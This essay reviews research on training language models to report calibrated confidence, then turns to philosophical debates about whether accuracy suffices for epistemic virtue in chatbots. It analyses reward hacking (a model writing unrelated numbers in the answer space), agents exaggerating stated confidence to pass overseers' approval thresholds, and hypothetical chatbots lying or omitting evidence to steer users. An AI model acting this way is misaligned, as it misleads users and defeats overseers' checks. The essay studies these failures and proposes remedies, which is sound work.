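For the main RLCR experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two necessary passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with its answer, and then state a probability.

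They compared it with the untrained model, the model trained for correctness, and several ways of adding a confidence to that model's answers afterwards. The strongest of these methods was a separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether an answer was right.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
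|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by about one point. But much of the improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence overall. Its Brier loss was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for stating 62.1% after every answer. The improvement in AUROC is more useful to a reader, because it means the probabilities help identify which answers to check.

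The results in mathematics were less one-sided. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on correctness alone. The classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. On other subjects, RLCR was less accurate than correctness training (50.9% against 52.5%), but its calibration error was lower (0.25 against 0.49).

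Before the mathematics training, the researchers also tried teaching the model to write better discussions of its own uncertainty. This raised its AUROC to 0.78 but cut its accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%. The model had got into the habit of finding the right answer and then writing an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a warning against this to the instructions restored accuracy to 49.8%.

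The reward affected calibration more than the discussion of uncertainty did. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the discussion, its error was still 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

Rewarding a model for abstaining was also less effective. A version that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer had a calibration error of 0.31 when it later stated probabilities. This is unsurprising, because such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%.

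RLCR trains a model to predict whether the grader will mark its answer correct. In the HotpotQA training, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the answer key exactly, so a model that knew the answer but was unsure of the expected wording should have stated a lower probability. If the key contained mistakes, training would likewise reward confidence in them.

### Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning

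In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the idea of penalising wrong answers according to a stated threshold. They first put a random threshold in each question and trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer only when its confidence exceeded the threshold. The model didn't learn to do this. It refused about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

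They then had the model state a probability and averaged the reward over all thresholds. With every threshold weighted equally, the average gives correctness minus Brier loss, so their main reward is the same as RLCR's.

A second version gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. It is correctness minus log loss, with a limit on extreme probabilities and a much larger bonus for being right. If the limits were 1% and 99%, a right answer would earn ln 99, or about 4.6 points, before subtracting the log loss. By Damani and colleagues' condition, that is just enough to stop the model from giving up on any answer at least 1% likely to be right.

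Wu and colleagues trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They measured calibration error with a smoothed measure that doesn't need bins.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 |
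| Log-loss version | 36.4% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, asked for a probability | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The small model trained with Brier loss was much worse than GPT-5 at mathematics but much better at predicting when its own answers were wrong. Its Brier loss was 0.161, compared with 0.239 if it had stated its average accuracy every time. GPT-5's loss was 0.208, compared with 0.218 if it had stated its own average, so its probabilities were little better than a constant guess. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and had no special training for this test, but the comparison shows that predicting one's own errors is partly a separate skill from solving the problems.

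Wu and colleagues got the lowest calibration error, 0.06, from a by-product of ordinary training. Some forms of reinforcement learning use a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward each attempt will earn. When the reward is for correctness, that prediction is a probability of being right, so they used it directly as the confidence estimate.

### Training only the stated number

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with the Brier loss, without reinforcement learning or a reward for correct answers. The model answers a question and a grader marks the answer. The method then calculates the Brier loss for each number the model could write as its confidence, from 0 to 100, and averages these losses, weighted by the probability the model gives to each number.

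Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write "90" or "50". The loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53, and training makes both numbers less likely and lower ones more likely. Over many questions, the loss is lowest if the model always writes the number closest to its chance of being right.

This reward scores only the stated confidence, an approach that made Damani and colleagues' model useless. ConfTuner avoids that collapse because its loss applies only to the confidence number, which the model writes after its answer. Training can still change the answers, because the same parameters produce both. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated reasoning steps.

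Training took four minutes on four graphics processors and needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions. It reduced calibration error in all three models tested, by very different amounts:

| Calibration error before and after | HotpotQA | Average of four other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

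Two earlier training methods, LACIE and SaySelf, left Llama's error on HotpotQA at about 0.3. They train models on substitutes for the probability that an answer is correct, such as another model's judgement of how confident the answer sounds, or agreement among repeated answers.

ConfTuner takes the least compute of the three approaches and suits a developer who is happy with a model's answers. The combined reward makes more sense when the model is still learning to solve problems, because its confidence can adjust as its ability improves.

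### New subjects, longer answers and larger models

All three methods improved calibration on subjects outside their training, but the models remained much less reliable there. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.21 on the other datasets. Such averages can also include good scores that result from luck. On CommonsenseQA, one of the other datasets, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because it always claimed 85% to 100% confidence and happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

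Wu and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested their mathematics-trained model on the short factual questions in SimpleQA and describe its calibration as on par with leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, close to Gemini's 0.45, though Grok's was 0.31 and GPT-5's was 0.10. But the small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.46 means that its stated confidence still averaged roughly 50%. Its Brier loss was 0.341, compared with the 0.058 it would have received for stating 0% confidence in every answer.

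Its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which is better evidence that some of the training carried over. The model seems to have learned to tell which of its answers are less likely to be right, but not how little it knows about the new subject. A modest number of graded questions from that subject might fix this. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.04 when they trained it on HotpotQA.

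A model needs to indicate which parts of a longer answer are doubtful. Marking every step for training is expensive, so Wu and colleagues had their model state a probability for each step of a mathematical solution but graded only the final result. They tried multiplying these probabilities to get a probability for the whole solution. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which may be about right if such solutions usually fail, but the reader can't tell where the mistake is. Using the lowest step's probability worked better, because the model can then give the whole solution 11% only by giving at least one step 11%.

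With that method, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, as judged by GPT-5, but the calibration error was still 0.26. The method also requires steps that lead to a checkable result, which a biography or a medical explanation doesn't have. Tan and colleagues describe a more direct method by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which a model states a probability for every sentence and receives a log-loss reward based on a verdict about each one. This works for ordinary prose, but the training is only as good as the fact-checker. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the reasoning before an answer, adding the confidence a model expresses there to an RLCR-style reward.

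The models trained in these experiments had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how the same training would affect leading models. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models would be more likely to exploit a badly designed reward. One experiment with ConfTuner suggests that a trained model could provide better probabilities for the answers of a model that users can't retrain. A trained Llama model assigned probabilities to answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its average calibration error over five sets of questions was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated probabilities.

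### When sounding confident also pays

Companies rarely train commercial models on a single reward. They also use people's ratings, and people may prefer replies that sound sure. An AI agent may also have to state its confidence before it acts, and software may let it proceed only if that number is high enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that such incentives undermine a proper scoring rule.

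Suppose a model earns a bonus b(p) that depends on its stated probability, minus its Brier loss. Near p = c, the expected Brier loss is almost flat, so a slight exaggeration costs next to nothing. If the bonus is rising at that point, exaggerating pays. The model should keep going until the extra loss cancels the extra bonus, which for a smooth bonus happens when

p = c + b′(p)/2

where b′ is the slope of the bonus. If the bonus rises steadily from 0 at 0% confidence to 0.2 at 100%, a model that is 60% sure should say 70%. A smooth bonus leaves honesty optimal at every credence only if it is constant. RLCR's reward for correctness is safe because it depends on the answer and not on the number beside it.

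Quadrupling the weight on the Brier loss would cut the exaggeration from 10 percentage points to 2.5. The correctness reward would also have to grow, or the model might again score highest by being wrong on purpose.

With a strict approval threshold, agents exaggerate mostly when their confidence is just below it. Suppose an agent must state 90% to get approval, which is worth 0.1. If it is 70% sure, it should exaggerate, because doing so loses only 0.2² = 0.04, but if it is 50% sure, it would lose 0.16 and should be honest.

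Lovén and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always combine choosing the best action, reporting its confidence honestly and acting without asking permission. This is nearly true by definition, because an honest agent won't get approval when its best action falls below the threshold. Their formula for how far an agent will exaggerate its confidence is more informative.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The agent must have some private information about its chance of success, which current models do, though imperfectly. Some of its best actions must fall below the threshold, which is almost certain in difficult work. Approval must become more likely as stated confidence rises, which is the purpose of a threshold.

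Two other assumptions are more doubtful. One is that approval never harms the agent. If the agent instead earned 1 point for an approved action that succeeded and lost t/(1 − t) points for one that failed, it would expect to gain from approval only when its credence in success was above t, so it would have no reason to exaggerate to get past a threshold of t. This remedy depends on someone finding out whether the action succeeded, and people who rate a chatbot's replies often don't know whether the replies are true.

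The argument also assumes that training finds the most rewarding behaviour. With a strict threshold, small exaggerations reduce an agent's reward until its stated probability reaches the threshold, so gradual training might leave an honest agent honest. Training is more likely to find the benefit of a large exaggeration if the model states a variety of probabilities during training.

Lovén and colleagues tested this by selecting among a model's answers rather than by training a model. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, and a program chose the answer with the highest score, calculated as the weighted approval bonus minus the Brier loss. Raising the bonus's weight from zero to four times that of the Brier loss increased the Brier loss of the chosen answers by 41%. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

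The program selected answers using the same bonus whose effect the experiment was testing, so some effect of this kind was to be expected. The experiment also measured confidence by token probabilities, because in an earlier trial the model had stated 100% confidence in 93% of the chosen answers. The results show that the incentive can matter with real model outputs, but not how strongly a model in training would respond.

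An overseer could allow for exaggeration by raising the threshold. If approval is worth 0.01 and the overseer wants to approve only agents that are at least 80% sure, a threshold of 90% selects the right agents. However, agents that are between 80% and 90% sure will all report 90%, so a report of 90% no longer means that the agent is 90% sure.

Lovén and colleagues prefer to pass doubtful tasks to a person or a more capable system, or to have the confidence reported by a separate critic that gets no reward for approval. Such a critic has no motive to exaggerate, but it needs to know as much as the agent does about the agent's chances of success. The separate classifier in the RLCR experiments also had no motive to exaggerate, but on unfamiliar subjects its AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model that judged its own answers.

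## Whether accuracy is enough for epistemic virtue

Suppose a developer trains a model until nearly all its claims are true and its stated probabilities have a very low average loss. Whether the model could still lack an epistemic virtue depends on why traits such as honesty, humility and carefulness are worth having. If they matter only because they lead to true beliefs, they would add little to a model that already gives people true beliefs.

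### Truth as the basic good

Alvin Goldman defended roughly this view, which philosophers call veritism. It has three steps:

1. True belief is the only thing that has epistemic value for its own sake.
2. Anything else with epistemic value, such as a good memory or an open mind, has it because it tends to lead to true beliefs.
3. So a trait or process is an epistemic virtue to the extent that it tends to produce true beliefs.

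In *Veritism Unswamped*, Sylvan defines veritism by the first step and notes that epistemologists often think the second follows from it. The third is close to Goldman's definition, which *Lucky Virtue and Neighbors Knickers Two Problems with Goldmans Veritistic Unitarianism* (2017) quotes from his essay "The Unity of the Epistemic Virtues".

It is unclear whether language models have beliefs, but people form beliefs by reading their answers. A veritist can still call a model virtuous to the extent that its answers tend to make those beliefs true. For beliefs that come in degrees, the standard is closeness to the truth under a scoring rule. Joyce's argument for coherent credences starts from the same idea.

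Veritism explains what very different virtues have in common. Good eyesight, patience and a willingness to hear objections all help people find out what is true. If patient people were wrong more often than hasty ones, we would probably stop counting patience as an epistemic virtue. But philosophers no longer take the view for granted. According to Pritchard's *In defense of veritism*, some now think there are several basic epistemic goods, and others think the basic good is knowledge or understanding. Pritchard finds their reasons for abandoning veritism weak.

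### Right by luck

In Sosa's terms, an answer is accurate if it is true, and apt if it is true because of the speaker's skill. Even a skilful speaker can give an accurate answer that isn't apt. In Linda Zagzebski's example, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. The man is his brother, but her husband is asleep in another chair, out of sight. Similarly, a model might look up a chemist's year of birth, find a page about someone else with the same name, and give the right year because the two were born in the same year.

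A veritist can reply that the third step already deals with luck, because it evaluates a process by what it tends to produce. One lucky answer is worth having but is weak evidence about the model, and luck mostly averages out over many questions.

The harder problem is deciding which process to evaluate. Suppose a model correctly says that Marie Curie was born in 1867. It might be right 60% of the time when answering factual questions, 80% when recalling dates and 99% when recalling dates about famous scientists. The answer belongs to all three groups, so the process that produced it could be assigned any of these reliabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the generality problem and notes that Goldman and Zagzebski both recognise it. Schwarz, in *The unity and disunity of epistemic values*, accepts truth as the only standard for ways of forming beliefs but doubts that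 any general principle separates the good ways from the bad. For a chatbot, the most useful grouping is probably one that users can recognise, such as questions about dates, rather than one that only the developer can identify.

Reliability also depends on the surroundings. In another well-known example, Henry points at the only real barn in a county full of convincing fakes and calls it a barn. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows it is one, but in surveys most non-philosophers say he does. A model that summarises search results may be reliable with a curated library but not on the open web, so an evaluator needs to specify the setting as well as the model.

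### What a reliable source adds

Zagzebski's best-known objection to views like Goldman's compares beliefs with coffee. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, if reliability is valuable only because it tends to produce truth, it adds nothing to a belief that is already true. Yet most people think knowing something is better than being right by accident. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth swamps that of the reliable source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* points out that the problem affects veritism in general.

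Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable source makes further true beliefs more likely. Suppose one program is right about capital cities 90% of the time, another picks at random from four options, and both correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital. The answers are equally good, but someone who keeps using the first program has a 90% chance of a right answer to the next question, compared with 25% for the second. Pritchard, in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, is sceptical of Goldman's treatment of the problem. One difficulty is that the extra value seems to belong to the program and not to the answer it has already given.

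Sylvan instead rejects the second step, arguing that something can get its value from its relation to truth without being a means to truth. The encyclopedia's example of such relational value is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value more than an exact copy. Greco and Riggs attribute the extra value of knowledge to the credit a knower deserves for reaching a true belief through ability.

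J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis question the objection itself. If reliability adds nothing to a true belief, it should also add nothing to a false one, because there it has failed to lead to the truth. Every belief is true or false, so reliability and good evidence would never add value to a belief, which seems too strong a conclusion.

The swamping problem matters less for someone using a chatbot, because they usually don't know whether the answer is true and can use the model's reliability to judge how far to trust it. A true answer reached by luck may also be less stable in practice. Plato thought that someone with only a true opinion about the road to Larissa might turn back if the road seemed to go the wrong way. A model that produced "Canberra" by chance might likewise change its answer if the user asked "Isn't it Sydney?"

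### Truths nobody needs

A model could be right every time by saying only things like "Seven is greater than three." Evaluators can prevent this in a test by choosing the questions, but veritists still need to explain why such a model would not be virtuous.

People who think accuracy is enough can say that a claim matters to the extent that it improves the reader's beliefs. A reader who is already 99.9% sure that seven is greater than three has a Brier loss of 0.000001, so becoming certain gains them almost nothing. If two medicines are safe together and a reader's credence in this rises from 50% to 95%, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0025.

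This reply handles obvious truths but not useless ones. Telling someone a stranger's telephone number greatly improves their credence in a claim they had no interest in. To rank that below the answer about the medicines, an evaluator has to consider what people want or need to know, which the truth of the claims doesn't determine. A veritist can accept this and say that which truths we should look for depends on our practical interests. That seems a fair defence, but it means that an accuracy score can't distinguish a helpful answer from a pointless one.

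Another worry is that a reader may learn a long list of facts without understanding how they fit together. *Understanding and veritism* (2024) suggests that this is one reason few philosophers now endorse veritism, but argues that valuing truth is compatible with making understanding the goal of inquiry.

### One falsehood for many truths

If true beliefs are what matter, it might be worth accepting a false one to gain many true ones. Roderick Firth raised this kind of objection, and *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (Berker, 2013) developed it. An atheist scientist, for example, might be able to get a grant only from a religious foundation that funds believers, and might use the money to discover many truths. By this standard, the scientist would do well to believe in God despite thinking the evidence is against it, but hardly anyone would call that belief justified.

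Berker compares veritism with moral theories that first decide which outcomes are good and then judge actions by how well they promote those outcomes. Critics object that such theories allow harming one person to benefit others. Moral philosophers have found ways to rule out some of these trade-offs. Berker argues that none of these methods works for beliefs, and that no epistemologist would accept all the trade-offs that follow from judging beliefs by the outcomes they promote.

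A chatbot could make a similar trade. Suppose it gets a suspicious user to accept twenty true claims about a vaccine by falsely saying that the user's own doctor has approved them. The user gains twenty true beliefs and one false one. A veritist might object that people will stop trusting the chatbot if they find out, but that objection doesn't apply to lies that nobody will discover.

A better reply is to judge each belief only by its own chance of being true. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* mentions a version of this view, in which people ought to believe what fits their evidence because doing so gives them the best chance of reaching the truth. Scoring rules treat individual claims in the same way. The loss for "Your doctor has approved this" depends on that claim alone, whatever the lie achieves elsewhere. But if an evaluator adds up the losses and rewards the total,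 a falsehood can again be traded for truths elsewhere. Evaluators can avoid this by treating a strategic falsehood as a fault that no number of truths can outweigh.

### Misleading with true claims

Suppose researchers have run ten equally good trials of a drug. Three found a benefit and seven didn't. A chatbot describes the three successful trials accurately and leaves out the rest.

Suppose also that a trial finds a benefit 60% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A successful trial then doubles the odds that the drug works, and an unsuccessful one multiplies them by 4/7. A reader who starts at 50% and thinks the three trials are all the evidence ends up 89% sure that the drug works. After seeing all ten trials, the reader would have been 14% sure. If the drug doesn't work, the chatbot has raised the reader's Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.79, whereas a full report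 would have reduced it to 0.02.

Every claim in the answer is true, so its precision is 100%. But a veritist who cares about the reader's beliefs would still call it a bad answer, so accurate claims are not enough even if truth is the only basic good.

Measuring coverage helps because it shows that the chatbot mentioned only three of the ten trials. But an answer that described three trials chosen at random would have the same coverage and be much less misleading on average. An evaluator also needs to check whether the omissions favour one conclusion, which requires knowing what the chatbot left out.

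The follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues recommend could also expose such omissions. A user might ask the model whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. If an auditing firm had published its judgements of many conversations, the user could also ask how the firm would judge this one.

Jason Kawall, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, has criticised virtue epistemologists for neglecting virtues that help other people gain knowledge, such as honesty and a willingness to explain one's reasons. These are the virtues that matter most in a chatbot, since its main purpose is to inform people.

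### Negligent falsehoods

Judging a system only by whether its claims turn out to be true can also be unfair, because the system may have had excellent evidence for a claim that was false. Evans and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators penalise a claim only if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

In their example, an AI system sells hats and says they block almost all ultraviolet light, but they block only the UVB part. Evaluators first estimate how accurate the claim is, using everything now known, including facts discovered after the sale. They then estimate how accurate it would have seemed to a competent AI system with the information the seller had or could easily have found. One method is to have a group of benchmark systems score the claim. If the evaluators' score and the benchmark score are both below a set threshold,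 the claim is a negligent falsehood.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and three sellers make the same claim about different hats. The first had a data sheet showing that its hats block only UVB. The second had a convincing but forged laboratory certificate. The third had no information, but its hats do block almost all ultraviolet light.

| Seller | Evaluators' score | Benchmark score | Judged by outcome | Negligent falsehood? |
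|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a correct data sheet | 0.05 | 0.20 | Wrong | Yes |
| Had a forged certificate | 0.05 | 0.90 | Wrong | No |
| Had no information | 0.98 | 0.30 | Right | No |

The standard excuses the second seller, which seems fair. But judging by outcome would give the seller's developer a stronger reason to check certificates. Evans and colleagues partly address this by holding developers responsible for information they should have given the system.

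The benchmark doesn't depend on how capable the AI seller is, because companies could otherwise escape blame by using weak systems. The seller's reasons for making the claim don't matter either, so evaluators don't have to establish what it believed or intended. Evans and colleagues add an exception for stated probabilities. If the evaluators' estimate is 30% and the benchmark's is 60%, a system that says 45% is not negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' estimate than the benchmark is.

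The main weakness of comparing systems with one another is that a mistake can go undetected if every system makes it. For example, if all the systems that sell hats have an incentive to exaggerate, the comparison won't reveal a problem. Evaluators could build their own benchmark systems, but Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this could be expensive. The benchmark should also become stricter as AI improves, so a claim that was excusable might be negligent a year later.

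### The polite liar

The third seller had no grounds for the claim and escaped blame because it was true. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that a virtuous speaker asserts things only as strongly as the evidence supports. On this view, the third seller is at fault, and the second, whose certificate looked genuine, is not.

DeVilling argues that training on human ratings encourages the third seller's fault. Raters tend to prefer complete, confident answers to admissions of ignorance, so models learn to answer confidently even when they lack the information. For example, a model without access to tracking data may tell someone that their package should arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling compares this to what Harry Frankfurt calls "bullshit". A liar pays attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes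 the right impression.

DeVilling also argues that good calibration wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 70% in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if the model writes "The answer is X" every time, readers will think it is sure.

This is a good reason to distrust tests of internal confidence, but it doesn't count against accuracy. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean 100%, the model's average Brier loss is 0.30. If it had said "70% likely" each time, the loss would have been 0.21. An evaluator who scores what readers see will therefore detect the fault.

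The claim about training is also too strong. DeVilling presents no new data and describes a reward based on human ratings in which truth plays no part. But raters mark down errors they notice, and developers also reward models for correct answers and can reward honest probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*, which is hard to explain if training always favours sounding sure.

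DeVilling proposes dividing the confidence a claim expresses by the strength of the evidence for it. A ratio of 1 is ideal. If a model expresses 90% confidence in a claim that its evidence supports to a degree of 30%, the ratio is 3. DeVilling admits that nobody yet knows how to measure the strength of evidence in practice. The obvious way to test a proposed measure is to see whether claims with strong support by that measure are true more often than claims with weak support. Even this standard would therefore have to be checked against accuracy.

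### Measuring restraint

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, turned part of this idea into a test. They wrote 3,000 questions that models should generally not be able to answer. A quarter were about invented people, places or works, a quarter about events after the models' training data ended, and a quarter about very obscure facts. The rest came with a document from which the researchers had removed the answer.

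Şenol and colleagues' Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines three scores. The first, restraint, is the share of replies that decline or hedge. The second, avoidance of false assertions, is 1 minus the share of replies that state something false without qualification. The third is 1 minus the calibration error on unhedged answers. The researchers weighted these scores 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, according to how harmful they judged each fault to be. Fourteen models, tested with reasoning switched off, scored between 0.31 and 0.81. The table shows five of them.

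| Model | Restraint | Avoiding false assertions | Calibration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

When the researchers put the missing answers back into 259 of the documents, the models got 99.2% of the questions right, so the low scores were not due to poor reading. GPT-5.4-mini made no mistakes on this test but ranked twelfth of 14 for honesty.

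The results also raise doubts about whether a model has one general trait of humility. Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented things and first on documents with missing answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first and eleventh. The philosopher Mark Alfano has raised similar doubts about people because their intellectual habits can change with trivial circumstances such as mood. A company that wants a model to admit when a document lacks an answer should therefore test that directly.

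A simple program sorted the replies, with only moderate reliability. Two people who labelled a sample of 560 replies agreed closely (a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the program's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41. The program tended to miss restraint, but did so less often for the Claude models, which helped their scores. The four Claude models still ranked in the top four when scored with the human labels.

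A more basic problem is that the measure can reward a model for withholding correct answers. If a model declines a question that it would have answered correctly without hedging, its restraint score rises and its score for avoiding false assertions stays the same. Across the panel, 23.6% of the replies about obscure facts were correct and unhedged. Withholding those replies would raise the overall score by about 0.018, leaving calibration aside. A model that declined 2,999 questions and answered the other one correctly with 100% confidence would get an almost perfect score. On its own, the measure can't distinguish humility from unhelpfulness. Şenol and colleagues recommend using it alongside a test of questions that models can answer.

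### From outputs to process

Forethought expects that factual accuracy may become a solved problem, and wants tests to cover other virtues, including calibration, clarity, thoroughness and precision. It also wants tests for faults such as loyalty to the model's developer and flattery of users. To test for loyalty, an evaluator could describe a dispute between two companies, then swap their names and ask again. To test for flattery, the evaluator could change the opinion that the user seems to hold.

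Several of these tests can detect inaccuracy without an answer key. If a model's verdict on the same facts changes with the companies' names, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. Testing for thoroughness can reveal a different problem, such as an answer that leaves out unsuccessful drug trials.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, ask for competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. Competence includes keeping knowledge up to date. For example, a model that learns there is a new pope should also revise, where necessary, what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. Falsifiability means that a system can show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources and what would prove it wrong. Virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness, humility and looking for evidence against one's own views.

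The two lists overlap, but Forethought mainly tests what a model says under different conditions, while Marchal and colleagues also want to inspect how it reached its conclusions. *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* gives one reason to care about both. A system with only reliable abilities is limited to the settings where those abilities work, so it also needs habits that help it investigate and monitor itself.

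Marchal and colleagues argue that if AI systems come to understand important subjects better than people do, evaluators will have to judge the process behind their outputs instead of the outputs' accuracy. They would look at whether a claim is plausible and testable and whether the reasoning is consistent. Evaluators can't check an answer for accuracy if nobody is able to work out the correct one.

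But process is hard to judge on its own. A set of claims can be perfectly consistent and still false, and a claim may seem plausible only because it fits what people already believe. Marchal and colleagues also accept that the reasoning a model displays may be made up afterwards to justify its answer, and that methods for examining its internal workings may not scale to the largest models. They cite research in which people trusted a system too much just because it gave an explanation.

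People can sometimes check the answers of a system that outperforms them. They can test a predicted protein structure, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true, even if they couldn't have made the prediction themselves. The testability that Marchal and colleagues ask for is valuable because it makes such checks possible.

Some claims can't be checked in time to be useful, such as a prediction about a policy's effects in thirty years. Evaluators then need evidence about how the model reached the claim, but they can first test how well that kind of evidence predicts accuracy. Suppose they audit a model's reasoning on 1,000 questions with known answers. If the model is right 95% of the time when its reasoning passes the audit and 70% of the time when it fails, the audit helps predict whether an answer is true. If the figures are 85% and 84%, the audit barely helps, however rigorous it looks.

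An audit that works on questions people can answer might still fail on harder ones. Evaluators can reduce this risk by recording the audit's verdicts on questions nobody can answer yet, then checking those verdicts as the answers become known.
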